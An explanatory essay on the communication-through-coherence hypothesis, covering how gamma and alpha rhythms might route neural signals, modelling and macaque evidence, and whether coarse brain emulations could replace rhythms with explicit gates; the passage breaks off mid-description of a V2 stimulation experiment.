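# Communication through coherence, and whether an emulated brain could route signals by explicit gates instead

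## The routing problem and what a coarse emulation leaves out

Communication through coherence (CTC), proposed by the neuroscientist Pascal Fries in 2005, is a hypothesis about how one group of neurons influences another at a particular moment. Groups of neurons often fire in rhythm. According to CTC, two groups exchange signals effectively only when their rhythms line up in time, so the pattern of alignment determines which signals get through.

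The hypothesis bears on brain emulation, the project of building a computer model of a particular brain that works the way the brain does. Such models take a lot of computation, which could be reduced by leaving out the rhythms and using an explicit switch to determine which signals pass. Whether this would lose anything important depends on what the rhythms do in a living brain and on what consciousness consists in, and neither question is settled.

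### The routing problem

Neurons influence one another through synapses, the contact points where a signal from one cell makes another more or less likely to fire. Synapses can strengthen or weaken slightly within a second, but the wiring as a whole stays the same over a few hundred milliseconds. In that time, a person's attention can shift, so that they stop acting on one thing and start acting on another.

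Fries's 2005 proposal, *A mechanism for cognitive dynamics*, starts from this mismatch. Its example is a person who must respond to a dot on one side and ignore the same dot elsewhere. Both dots excite cells in visual areas of the brain, and both groups of cells have anatomical routes to the areas that prepare a response. When the instruction changes, the person responds to the side that was irrelevant a moment ago. No new connections have grown, so something other than the wiring must determine which dot the person responds to. Fries later described such flexibility as resting "on the backbone of the more rigid anatomical structure".

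Routing means determining which of several anatomically connected signals influences a receiving group at a given moment. A small formula shows where the problem lies. Suppose a receiving group gets input from a left-dot group and a right-dot group:

input = a(left) × W(left) × r(left) + a(right) × W(right) × r(right)

Here r is how strongly each sending group fires, W is the fixed anatomical strength of its pathway, and a is a factor that can change from moment to moment. The pathway's effective weight is a × W. With equal wiring and equal firing, setting a to 1 on the left and 0.1 on the right makes the left dot ten times as influential as the right. The routing problem is to find what sets a in a real brain. Under CTC, the alignment of rhythms does this. Alternatively, attention may simply make the favoured group fire more, which would change r but not a.

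### Spikes, rhythms and phase

A spike is the electrical pulse, about a millisecond long, by which a neuron signals to other neurons. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Twenty spikes in half a second make a rate of 40 per second, whether they are evenly spaced or tightly bunched. A firing rate therefore does not record the spike timing that communication through coherence depends on.

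A population rhythm appears when many cells in a group tend to fire together, fall quiet together and then fire together again. A single cell may skip most cycles and still fire at the usual point in the others. The rhythm that matters most here is the gamma rhythm, for which Fries (2015), in *Rhythms for Cognition*, gives a range of 30 to 90 cycles per second. One cycle lasts between about 11 and 33 milliseconds (ms) across that range, and 25 ms at 40 cycles per second.

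Phase is the position within one cycle, given as an angle from 0° to 360°. If the peak of a 25 ms cycle counts as 0°, a spike 5 ms after the peak falls at 72°. Small delays therefore cause large phase shifts. A signal that takes 10 ms to travel between two areas arrives 144° later in the cycle than it left.

Researchers rarely record every cell in a group. Instead, they often place an electrode in the tissue and record the local field potential, the summed electrical signal of nearby cells. When many cells act in step, their contributions add up and the signal swings with the group's rhythm. Otherwise, the contributions largely cancel. The local field potential is an indirect measure, since a swing in it does not show which cells fired.

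Coherence is a stable phase relation between two rhythms. Two rhythms that always peak a quarter of a cycle apart are fully coherent, whereas two rhythms whose offset wanders are not, even if both run at about 40 cycles per second. To measure coherence, researchers cut two recordings into many short stretches and note the phase difference in each. Coherence at a given frequency is close to 1 if the difference is the same in every stretch and close to 0 if it varies at random. The relation matters in CTC because a group of neurons has a rhythm that makes it alternately easier and harder to excite, so a signal has more effect if it arrives at the right phase.

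### Which emulations can represent a gamma cycle

How much of this a computer model reproduces depends on its level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description". It gives the standard list of eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions. The levels that matter for gamma are near the top.

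| Level in the roadmap | What the model tracks | Can it represent a 25 ms cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| 2: brain region connectivity | Whole areas as functional modules, and the links between them | No |
| 3: population model | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons | Only if the average covers much less than one cycle |
| 4: spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses | Yes, if the model's cells fall into rhythm |
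| 5: electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | Yes, on the same condition |

A coarse emulation, which tracks the average activity of groups of neurons rather than individual spikes, belongs at level 3 or above it in the table, and a spike-level emulation belongs at level 4 or below it.

Level 3 is the awkward case because averaging over time can remove a gamma rhythm from a group's firing while preserving its average rate. Suppose the firing rises and falls smoothly 40 times a second. Averaging over a window of length T shrinks that swing to a fraction |sin(πfT)/(πfT)| of its true size, where f is the frequency. A 5 ms window keeps about 94 percent of the swing, and a 10 ms window keeps about 76 percent. A 25 ms window removes it completely because every window spans exactly one full cycle. A 100 ms window leaves less than a tenth of the swing at any gamma frequency.

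A coarse emulation can still have rhythms. Some population models respond within a few milliseconds and can oscillate at gamma frequencies. Other coarse emulations use averages that change too slowly to reproduce gamma. If the brain routes signals by phase, these emulations would have its wiring and firing rates but lack the mechanism that selects between signals, so both dots in the dot task would drive the response.

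Sandberg and Bostrom write that if coherent oscillations matter to the brain and emerge from the properties of neurons and networks, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce the coherence. Nobody would have to program it in, or even understand it. A coarse emulation might not produce it, so its builders have to know what it does before they can replace it.

Whether an emulation can stop at a coarse level depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour is insensitive to details below a certain scale. Computers have this property, so one can emulate a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits, but turbulent fluids do not. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a cut-off at the level of cortical minicolumns, small clusters of neurons, less likely than one at the level of synapses. In an informal poll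 at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was likewise that emulation would need levels 4 to 6, although two participants were more optimistic about high-level models. The poll recorded the opinions of a small group and did not concern gamma rhythms in particular.

### What exists so far

No one has built a working emulation of a human brain at any of these levels. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough recent survey, and it reports meaningful progress only in small animals. It describes a 2024 fruit fly model by Philip Shiu (a co-author of the survey) and colleagues, with more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections taken from a wiring map. The model's neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, simple units that add up their inputs, slowly lose the total, and fire when it crosses a threshold. The model agreed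 with 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming. But its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so it has no ongoing rhythm for a signal to meet. The survey notes that no one has yet simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their resting levels. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems has since connected a version of this model to a simulated body, though the company had not released the connecting part.

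The largest mouse simulation covers the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and modeled neurons in more detail than simple spiking units do. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain* lists studying how brain waves support attention among the simulation's possible uses, which is close to the question CTC addresses.

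Human-scale models exist too, but a model can track every spike and still not reproduce the phase relations of any actual brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They estimated the connections between small blocks of tissue from brain scans, kept the synapses static, and drew each synapse's strength and transmission delay at random from a bell curve. Random delays seriously affect anything that depends on phase, since an error of 5 ms shifts a signal by 72° at 40 cycles per second. Feng and colleagues also describe the activity of their healthy network as "asynchronous yet stable".

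An earlier human-scale model, built at Fudan University in 2024, had a similar number of neurons but far fewer connections. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, it averaged 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure, and ran at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time. The mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, said researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

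The available recordings would also push even an ambitious project towards a coarse model. Detecting a 40-per-second rhythm requires more than 80 samples per second. Calcium imaging, which follows large numbers of neurons by the light of a fluorescent indicator, often takes between 1 and 30, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. One large mouse dataset covers about 75,000 neurons at 6 to 10 samples per second. Faster methods reach fewer cells. One voltage-imaging experiment, for example, followed just over 300 spiking neurons at 400 samples per second. Builders who fit a model to the broad, slow recordings can get the average activity right and still learn nothing about gamma phase.

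### Replacing the rhythm with a gate

An explicit gate is a variable in a model that directly multiplies a pathway's signal, so it routes signals without any rhythm. In the dot task, a model could multiply the left dot's signal by 1 and the right dot's by 0, then swap the two numbers when the instruction changes.

In the formula above, the gate is the factor a. Whatever form the gate takes, its appeal is that the model keeps the routing and drops the 25 ms cycle. Whether the result still counts as an emulation depends on the level of description. Two brain states may have identical average activity and differ only in phase. A model that treats them as the same state does not reproduce the brain's causal dynamics at the level of spikes, though it may match the dynamics at the level of averages. The level of detail at which we call two systems equivalent is their functional grain, and no fact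 about computers determines which grain is right.

The proposal to replace rhythms with gates therefore raises two questions. Do the gates perform the same function as the rhythms, and does consciousness depend on anything beyond that function?

Whether explicit gates can do the same work as coherence is a question for neuroscience and engineering. It depends on whether the brain routes signals by phase, whether a gate can send the same signals to the same places at the same moments, and whether the rhythm has side effects that a gate would lack. Experiments can bear on all three. A gated model that responded to the wrong dot, or switched sides too slowly, would not be doing the same work, whatever anyone thought about consciousness.

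Experiments of that kind cannot by themselves settle the question about consciousness. Suppose a gated model routes every signal correctly. If rhythms matter to consciousness only because they get signals to the right places, replacing them with gates is harmless. But if synchronous timing is constitutive of consciousness, meaning that it is part of what consciousness is and not just a means of producing it, the gated model could lack something even though its behaviour never went wrong. Some neuroscientists think coherence results from communication and does not control it. If they are right, the rhythm never did the routing, but removing it could still matter to consciousness if timing is constitutive.

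Brain emulation researchers have mostly asked whether an emulation would do the same work as a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom listed "mind emulation", a model with the same kind of subjective experience as the original brain, as a separate success criterion. They then set it aside, remarking that it was not obvious how far reproducing a brain's activity and behaviour would entail it. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues also left consciousness out of their survey.

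## How rhythmic timing selects one signal over another

### Why a group's sensitivity rises and falls

Gamma rhythms come from a loop between excitatory neurons, which make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. When many excitatory neurons in a group fire at about the same time, they set off the inhibitory neurons around them, which quieten the whole group a few milliseconds later. As the inhibition wears off, the excitatory neurons with the strongest input reach their firing threshold first, and the next gamma cycle begins.

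This loop makes the group alternately easier and harder to excite, as CTC requires. As the inhibition fades, many cells are close to threshold, so a spike arriving then can easily make them fire. The same spike does almost nothing if it arrives in the middle of the inhibition. According to *Phase-locking patterns underlying effective communication in exact firing rate models*, input has to reach the receiving group in each cycle when inhibition has cleared or is at its lowest.

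In the dot task with equal wiring and equal firing, suppose the left-dot, right-dot and receiving groups all run at 40 cycles per second. The left-dot group's spikes arrive in a volley every 25 ms, just as the receiving group's inhibition has faded, so the receiving group fires. That firing sets off the next wave of inhibition. The right-dot group's volley arrives 12.5 ms after the left-dot one, while the receiving group is inhibited. To respond to the right-dot group instead, the receiving group has to shift its rhythm by half a cycle, but no synapse has to change.

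A competing group can also run at another frequency. At 50 cycles per second, its volleys come every 20 ms, so each one arrives 5 ms earlier in the receiving group's cycle than the one before. The pattern repeats every five volleys. Some volleys arrive at a good moment and others at a bad one, so their average effect is intermediate.

Rhythm also helps a sending group in a way that does not depend on the receiver's phase. A neuron adding up its inputs loses part of the running total every millisecond, so a hundred spikes that arrive within 3 ms push it closer to its threshold than a hundred spikes spread over 25 ms. *Rhythms for Cognition* lists this coordinated arrival among the benefits of synchronization. But it does not favor either of two equally synchronized senders, so the receiving group needs its own rhythm to select between them.

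The receiving group's rhythm can synchronize with the sender's without an outside pacemaker. A volley that makes the receiving group fire also triggers its wave of inhibition, which resets the timing of its rhythm. After a few such volleys, the two groups run at the same frequency with a steady lag, which neuroscientists call entrainment. *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* cites computer models in which a gamma-rhythmic input entrains a network of excitatory and inhibitory units, strengthening that input's effect and weakening that of its competitors.

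### Travel time between groups

In CTC, a spike's effect depends on the receiving group's phase when it arrives, and spikes take time to travel. A delay of d seconds at a frequency of f cycles per second shifts the phase by 360° × f × d, so a 5 ms delay shifts it by 72° at 40 cycles per second and by 144° at 80.

For the 40-cycle rhythm, the receiving group should reach its sensitive moment 5 ms after the sending group fires. Two groups that peak at the same instant are misaligned for communication unless the delay between them is negligible or equals a whole cycle. *Phase-Coherence Transitions and Communication in the Gamma Range between Delay-Coupled Neuronal Populations* gives the requirement as a constant phase difference, which need not be zero.

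Delays make two-way communication harder. Suppose area A sends spikes to area B with a 5 ms delay, and B's rhythm lags A's by the ideal 72°. If B's spikes also take 5 ms to travel back, they reach A 144° after A's own peak, close to A's least sensitive phase. The lag that best carries signals from A to B therefore nearly blocks signals from B to A. In the original version of CTC, groups communicated in both directions by oscillating in step, with no lag. With these delays, each group would receive the other's spikes 72° late, so neither direction would work well.

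*Communication through coherence with inter-areal delays* (2015) therefore replaces the zero-lag arrangement with two one-way mechanisms, each with its own delay. An area would need separate rhythmic channels for sending and receiving signals, and the visual system may have such channels. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* describes stronger gamma influences from early visual areas to later ones, and stronger influences in the slower beta rhythm (roughly 14 to 25 cycles per second) in the reverse direction.

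### What Fries changed in 2015

When Fries revised the theory in 2015, he described the cycle as a short period of excitation followed by a longer period of inhibition. On his account, gamma is fast enough for a volley to activate the receiving cells before the inhibition that follows can stop it. A short sensitive period also makes the timing more selective, because a competing volley is more likely to miss it.

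He also explained more fully why the attended signal gets through. Attention makes the attended group's gamma rhythm stronger and slightly faster, and the receiving group follows that rhythm and falls out of step with the others. A higher frequency can help because a faster group gains a little on a slower one with every cycle. Once it is ahead, its volley arrives first after the inhibition fades. The receiving group's response then triggers new inhibition, which is in place when the slower group's volley arrives.

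Bonnefond, Kastner and Jensen (2017), in *Communication between Brain Areas Based on Nested Oscillations*, find the theory less clear about how the ignored group gets out of step. It could drift at random within the same frequency range, run at a different frequency, or keep a fixed offset such as half a cycle. These options differ greatly in how well they keep out the ignored signal.

In the 2015 version, higher areas also control the gamma influences through slower alpha and beta rhythms, at 8 to 20 cycles per second, and attention samples the scene in a theta rhythm, at 7 to 8 cycles per second. One theta cycle lasts 125 to 143 ms, enough for about five gamma cycles at 40 per second.

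### The effective weight of a rhythmic input

*Phase Difference between Model Cortical Areas Determines Level of Information Transfer* distinguishes rhythms that act as tags, which mark cells as members of one assembly, from rhythms that act as filters, which make a receiving circuit respond only to input at a particular phase or frequency. In CTC, rhythms act as filters.

Let the sending group's firing rate swing around an average r:

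input = r × (1 + s cos ωt)

Here s is the depth of the swing, between 0 (no rhythm) and 1 (firing falls to zero once per cycle), and ωt is the phase at time t. The receiving group's gain, meaning how much output it produces per unit of input, swings too:

gain = 1 + m cos(ωt − Δφ)

Here, m is the depth of this swing, and Δφ is the phase difference between the arrival of the input's peak and the receiving group's most sensitive moment, so it already includes travel time.

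The effect of the input at each instant is the product of the two. Multiplying out gives a constant, two terms that swing at the rhythm's own frequency, and the term sm cos ωt cos(ωt − Δφ). Over whole cycles, the two swinging terms average to zero. The product of cosines equals half of cos Δφ plus half of a cosine at twice the frequency, which also averages to zero. What remains is

average effect = r × (1 + (sm/2) cos Δφ)

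The factor that multiplies r is the quantity a from the routing formula. The table below gives its value when both swings are 0.8 deep, so that sm/2 is 0.32. The last column is for a different kind of gain, discussed later, which swings around 0 instead of 1.

| Input | a, if the gain averages 1 | a, if the gain averages 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (Δφ = 0°) | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 72° off | 1.10 | 0.10 |
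| Quarter of a cycle off (90°) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half a cycle off (180°, antiphase) | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| Different frequency, over a long enough time | 1.00 | 0 |
| No rhythm | 1.00 | 0 |

With the ordinary gain in the middle column, alignment changes an input's weight only modestly. The aligned input has 1.94 times the weight of the antiphase input and 1.32 times the weight of an input at another frequency. If the ignored dot made its cells fire twice as much as the attended dot's cells, it would have the larger effect even with antiphase timing. With the deepest possible swings (s and m both at 1), the aligned input has 3 times the weight of an antiphase competitor (1.5 against 0.5), so the ordinary gain cannot produce the tenfold difference in the earlier dot example.

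Sharper timing strengthens the selection. If all the sender's spikes arrive in one tight volley, their effect equals the gain at that instant. When m is 0.8, the gain is 1.8 for an aligned volley and 0.2 for an antiphase one, a ratio of 9. The receiver can also sharpen its timing, in line with the short excitation and longer inhibition that Fries describes. If it responds only during one quarter of each cycle, with four times the average gain, a tight volley has a weight of 4 in that quarter and 0 at any other time.

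Neither change stops an input with no rhythm from leaking through. Its spikes arrive evenly at all phases, so its weight is the average gain, whatever the gain's shape. In the last example, that weight is 1, and the target's is 4. Three unrhythmic competitors that each fire as much as the target would together have three quarters of its effect. An input at a frequency far from the receiver's leaks in the same way.

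### Gain that turns negative

The leak disappears if the average gain is zero, which requires the gain to be negative for part of each cycle. A spike that arrives while the gain is negative lowers the receiving group's output. *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals* (Akam and Kullmann, 2012) builds its mathematical model around this idea.

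Ordinary neural circuitry could produce such a gain. Suppose each incoming signal excites the receiving cells directly and also inhibits them through nearby inhibitory neurons. If the two effects are equal, the signal has no net effect. If a rhythm makes the inhibitory neurons alternately less and more responsive, excitation is stronger when they are less responsive, and inhibition is stronger when they are more responsive.

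The last column of the table shows that only an input that oscillates in time with the gain gets through. An input with no rhythm adds to the output in one half of the cycle and subtracts as much in the other, so its average effect is zero. The same holds for an input at a clearly different frequency. Akam and Kullmann call the rejected inputs orthogonal to the gain, meaning that the product of the two averages to zero.

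The antiphase input is an exception because its weight is −0.32, as large as the target's but with the opposite sign, so the receiving group subtracts the ignored signal from its output when it should leave that signal out. If the gain follows a plain cosine, a competitor at the same frequency is best placed a quarter of a cycle from the target, where its weight is zero. With tight volleys, the gain can instead stay close to zero except when the target fires.

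Cancelling also weakens the signal. The aligned input now counts for 0.32 of its firing, down from 1.32. Other inputs cancel only on average. Neurons fire somewhat at random, so an unrhythmic group will produce a few more spikes in one half of a cycle than in the other, leaving a residue that can obscure the target's signal.

### A spiking model that switches between four inputs

Formulas of this kind don't show whether model neurons that fire irregularly could select one signal over another. Akam and Kullmann (2010), in *Oscillations and Filtering Networks Support Flexible Routing of Information*, tested a closely related idea with spiking neurons. Four networks, each with 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, sent their output to one receiving network. Each represented a different orientation, an angle between 0° and 180°. The task was to recover the angle represented by one chosen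 network while the other three were equally active.

Each excitatory neuron in an input network had a preferred angle and fired most when the stimulus matched it, so the network's firing, plotted against preferred angle, formed a hump over the true angle. From 50 ms of one network's activity alone, Akam and Kullmann could estimate the angle with an error of about 1.4° (the standard deviation of the estimates). When the activity of four networks was added together, their humps overlapped with nothing to mark which one belonged to the target, and the error rose to 38.8°. A blind guess would have an error of about 52°.

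They then switched the chosen network into a gamma rhythm of about 41 cycles per second by adjusting the strengths of some of its inputs. Its excitatory neurons fired at nearly the same average rate as before (5.3 spikes per second, compared with 5.0). Each neuron still fired irregularly, but the population's combined activity now rose and fell rhythmically. The neurons with the highest average rates also had the largest swings, so the size of the swing formed a second hump over the same angle. The three unrhythmic networks contributed almost nothing to it. When Akam and Kullmann measured the size of the 41-per-second swing in the combined input, the error fell to 3.5°.

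The experimenters made that measurement with a frequency analysis that neurons cannot run, so they built a receiving network of 2,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory cells to do the same with spikes. The input reached the excitatory cells both directly and through the inhibitory cells, and the two routes balanced, so a steady input produced no output. The inhibitory cells also inhibited one another, which made them respond most strongly to inputs at roughly 25 to 40 cycles per second. At 40 cycles per second, their response lagged the input by about 90°, or 6 ms.

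This lag lets the rhythmic signal through. If the excitation is 1 + s cos ωt, the inhibition, a quarter of a cycle later, is 1 + s sin ωt. The steady parts cancel, leaving s(cos ωt − sin ωt), which oscillates with 1.4 times the amplitude of either part. The excitatory cells fire at its peaks. If the input has no rhythm, s is zero and the excitation and inhibition cancel completely. With one rhythmic and three unrhythmic networks as input, the spiking network's output had an error of 4.3°, only slightly larger than that of the frequency analysis.

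Selection also has to keep up with shifts of attention. After the rhythm moved from one network to another, the output took about 150 ms, or six gamma cycles, to reach full accuracy, mostly because the new rhythm had to build up. Briefly exciting the newly chosen network's inhibitory neurons started the rhythm at full strength and cut the delay to 75 ms.

The model can also separate several rhythmic inputs if their frequencies differ, much as a radio receiver separates stations. Akam and Kullmann gave three of the input networks rhythms at 16, 41 and 100 cycles per second and left the fourth without one. A frequency analysis recovered all three angles from a 125 ms stretch of the combined activity, with errors of about 2°. The spiking receiver, tuned to 40 cycles per second, extracted the signal at 41 cycles per second with an error of 4.6°.

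The model is related to CTC but does not demonstrate it directly, because nothing in it adjusts the phase between sender and receiver. A sender's signal gets through if its rhythm has the right frequency, and the receiver's inhibitory cells follow that rhythm with their built-in lag. Recordings from both networks would show coherence whenever the signal got through, even though no separate process had aligned them. *Principles of large-scale neural interactions* (Vinck, Uran and colleagues, 2023) accordingly distinguishes CTC from communication through resonance, which depends on how strongly a receiver responds to particular frequencies.

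Akam and Kullmann reported that their model's accuracy fell as they added more non-rhythmic networks, because each contributes a little random activity in the gamma range. A competing network that also had a gamma rhythm severely impaired the selection. The output was rhythmic too, so a second stage of the same kind could not use it until something removed the rhythm. Visual signals pass through many stages, so a brain that routed them this way would have to remove the rhythm repeatedly.

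### Competitors in the same frequency band

The damage done by rhythmic competitors matters for CTC because, in its usual form, the attended and ignored groups both have gamma rhythms. In their 2012 study, Akam and Kullmann asked how well selection by timing could work in the best case. They gave each input network 10,000 simplified neurons and a rhythm of about 50 cycles per second, added up the receiving network's output over 100 ms, and used a computer search to find the gain pattern that recovered the target's angle most accurately. A failure in this model is stronger evidence than one in a hand-built model, because the search should have found a better gain pattern if one existed. The model assumes that the receiver multiplies its input by the gain. Akam and Kullmann also tried some more complicated receivers, which did no better, but they could not try them all.

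The measure of success was Fisher information, which here is 1 divided by the average squared error. A hundred times more information therefore means a typical error ten times smaller.

The target's rhythm has to be strong. Akam and Kullmann measure synchronization from 0, when spikes are equally likely at every phase, to 1, when all spikes fall at the same phase. When the competitors had no rhythm, raising the target's synchronization from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplied the information by 26, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplied it by another 3.65. The effective-weight calculation predicts similar factors of 25 and 3.2. With a gain that averages zero, the target's weight grows in proportion to its synchronization while the random background stays the same, so the information should grow with the square of synchronization. Most of the signal is therefore lost when the rhythm is weak. Akam and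 Kullmann note that some recorded gamma rhythms do look weak, although synchronization is hard to measure.

Rhythmic competitors cause a worse problem if they drift at random in the target's frequency band. When neurons fired once per second on average, these competitors cut the information by a factor of 5.7 compared with competitors that had no rhythm. At ten spikes per second they cut it by a factor of 27.8, which makes the error more than five times as large.

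This result is surprising because a drifting competitor has a random phase, so cos Δφ and the competitor's weight both average to zero. But they do so only over a long time. In any one 100 ms stretch, the competitor's phase offset can take any value, so with the swings in the table its weight can be anything from −0.32 to 0.32. If the offset holds steady through the stretch, the typical size of the weight is 0.32/√2, or 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the target. Three such competitors together produce interference of about 0.39, more than the target's weight. Higher firing rates do not help, because they strengthen the interference as much as the signal.

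Competitors reduce accuracy much less if their rhythms differ reliably from the target's. When their frequencies were far enough from the target's, accuracy was about as good as with unrhythmic competitors. A fixed phase difference also worked. It gave better accuracy than unrhythmic competitors when inputs were strongly synchronized, because the gain could stay near zero except when the target fired, but worse accuracy when synchronization was weak or moderate. In all these arrangements, accuracy fell sharply unless the receiver added up its input over at least about two cycles of the target's rhythm, which is 50 ms at 40 cycles per second.

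Something must also determine which rhythm the receiving group follows. In the main version of the model, an outside control signal drives both the target and the receiver. In another version, the receiver takes its rhythm from the combined input, as in entrainment. This worked equally well when the competitors had no rhythm or a frequency far from the target's, but failed when they shared the target's band, because the combined input did not distinguish the target's volleys from the others. Entrainment therefore requires the attended group's rhythm to stand out, and in Fries's 2015 revision it does so by being stronger and faster.

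A small difference in frequency may not be enough to select one signal over another. In one set of monkey recordings that Akam and Kullmann discuss, the attended group's gamma rhythm was only about 4 percent faster than the ignored group's and about as strong. At 60 cycles per second, that is a difference of 2.4 cycles per second. The two rhythms take over 400 ms to drift apart by one full cycle, so they can hardly be separated by frequency within 100 ms.

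A slower rhythm could still make the scheme work. If a theta rhythm restarts both groups at the same phase about 7.5 times a second, the faster group gains 14° per gamma cycle and is about 115° ahead after eight cycles, when the next restart comes. The attended group would then lead throughout, but its lead would be small in the first cycles after each restart, so selection would be weak then. Akam and Kullmann mention the possibility of such restarts but leave open whether the brain uses them.

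In Akam and Kullmann's model, attention could not route signals efficiently by changing only the coherence between two areas, without changing the frequency, strength or phase arrangement of the rhythms. They conclude that when recordings show a change in coherence alone, it is more likely a consequence of signals getting through than the cause. This is the idea behind the rival account, coherence through communication. Their argument supports that account only in these cases, and recordings are needed to show how common they are.

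### Alpha rhythms as a frame for gamma

Gamma's short cycle makes alignment easy to disrupt, but a slower rhythm could set up the connection instead. Bonnefond and colleagues propose that alpha rhythms, at 8 to 13 cycles per second, do this while gamma activity carries the content. Their proposal combines CTC with an older idea, gating by inhibition, which treats alpha rhythms as pulses of inhibition about every 100 ms. A stronger alpha rhythm suppresses a group more, so the brain can block a pathway by strengthening alpha in the group that feeds it.

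In the dot task, the proposal is that when the person attends to the left, alpha becomes weaker in the left-dot group and the receiving group, and their alpha rhythms fall into step. Weaker alpha leaves a longer excitable period in each cycle. Gamma is "nested" in alpha, meaning that it occurs only in these periods. Because the periods coincide in the two groups, the left-dot group's gamma volleys reach the receiving group when it can respond. In the right-dot group, alpha is strong and out of step with the receiving group's, so gamma bursts are short and tend to arrive while the receiving group is inhibited.

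One advantage of a slow rhythm such as alpha is that it tolerates delay. A 10 ms travel time shifts the phase of a 10 Hz alpha rhythm by only 36°, compared with 144° for a 40 Hz gamma rhythm. Half an alpha cycle lasts 50 ms, long enough for two 40 Hz gamma cycles, the minimum in Akam and Kullmann's model. Weaker alpha would leave room for more gamma cycles.

Nesting also answers some objections to CTC. If one area connects to two later areas and only one should get its signal, entrainment by gamma cannot select between them, because the sender's gamma reaches both. The sender's alpha, however, could be in step with one and not the other. Another objection is that gamma frequency depends on visual contrast, so different parts of a single object could arrive at different gamma frequencies and be hard to combine. Fries has replied that parts of one object usually get similar attention and stand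 out to a similar degree, so their frequencies should be close. On the nested account, the parts can differ in frequency and still belong together because they fall within the same alpha cycle.

Bonnefond and colleagues are less definite about how the ignored group's alpha is out of step. It might be in antiphase with the receiver's, drift at random, or have a different frequency. If it drifts, they expect the stronger alpha inhibition to account for most of the blocking. In the routing formula, the ignored pathway would then lose influence mostly because its group fires less, which lowers r, and partly because its spikes are badly timed, which lowers a.

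Whether a coarse emulation needs a gate depends largely on which rhythm selects the signal. Averaging over 25 ms removes a 40-per-second gamma rhythm but keeps about 90 percent of the amplitude of a 10-per-second alpha rhythm. Bonnefond and colleagues also allow that the fast activity inside each alpha cycle may not be rhythmic. If they are right, an emulation that averages over 25 ms could still route signals by alpha, much as the brain does. If selection depends on gamma phase, as Fries proposes, the same emulation would need a gate.

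## Evidence on whether the brain routes signals by phase

Models show that rhythms could route signals, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do so in a living brain. CTC claims that a spike has more effect if it arrives at a particular phase of the receiving group's rhythm, and that the brain adjusts phases so that attended signals arrive at that phase and ignored signals do not. Experiments have to test these claims separately, because a receiving group could be sensitive to phase even if the brain never used that sensitivity to select signals.

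Most of the experiments are recordings from the visual areas V1, V2 and V4 of macaque monkeys. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and V2 and V4 come after it. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene it responds to. Receptive fields are larger in V4 than in V1 and V2, so two objects that excite separate groups of neurons in V1 or V2 can compete for the same V4 neurons, just as the two dots compete for one receiving group in the dot task.

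### Attention, coherence and reaction times

Bosman, Schoffelen and colleagues (2012), in *Attentional stimulus selection through selective synchronization between monkey visual areas*, placed electrodes on the surface of monkeys' brains and showed the animals two objects at once. Each object excited its own site in V1, and both excited the same V4 site equally. The V4 site synchronized mainly with the V1 site for the relevant object, at 60 to 80 cycles per second. That V1 site's peak gamma frequency was 2 to 3 cycles per second higher than the other V1 site's and 4 to 6 higher than V4's. Andreas Kreiter's laboratory in Bremen reported a similar result the same year from spikes and local field potentials recorded in two macaques.

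Later work linked phase to behaviour. Rohenkohl, Bosman and Fries (2018), in *Gamma Synchronization between V1 and V4 Improves Behavioral Performance*, had macaques report a change in an attended object and measured the gamma phase difference between V1 and V4 just before the change. The monkeys reacted more slowly when this difference was further from its usual value. Phase accounted for 13 to 31 ms of reaction time. The effect held only for the attended object, and the strength or phase of the gamma rhythm within either area did not explain it. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* extends this to recordings from 15 areas of two macaques. Reactions were fast when visual areas synchronized in gamma and areas nearer the front of the brain synchronized in beta, and unusual phase relations slowed reactions in both bands.

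These findings fit CTC, but they would also appear if poor transmission caused the unusual phase differences instead of resulting from them. Suppose V4's recorded signal combines a delayed copy of V1's rhythm with V4's own activity. On a trial when little of V1's signal gets through, V4's own activity dominates the recording and the phase difference wanders from its usual value. The monkey also reacts slowly, because V4 received a weak signal. The controls used by Rohenkohl and colleagues exclude some versions of this explanation, such as a V1 rhythm that happens to be weak on slow trials, but they can't exclude every hidden factor that affects both phase and speed. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* calls the evidence for CTC circumstantial and notes that definitive causal evidence was still lacking.

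### Single pulses at random phases

Testing whether phase has a causal effect requires an input whose timing the brain does not control. In *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex*, Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025) created such an input by passing single pulses of current through an electrode in V2, and recorded the resulting activity in V4.

Two male macaques learned to attend to one of several outlined shapes while looking at a central point. The shapes changed continuously into other shapes in one-second cycles. After two to four cycles, the attended shape returned to its original form, and the monkey had to release a lever within about half a second. Two of the shapes lay inside the receptive field of the recorded V4 cells. One of them also lay inside the receptive field of the V2 cells next to the stimulating electrode, so the researchers could stimulate V2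 cells that responded to the attended shape in some trials and to an ignored shape in others.

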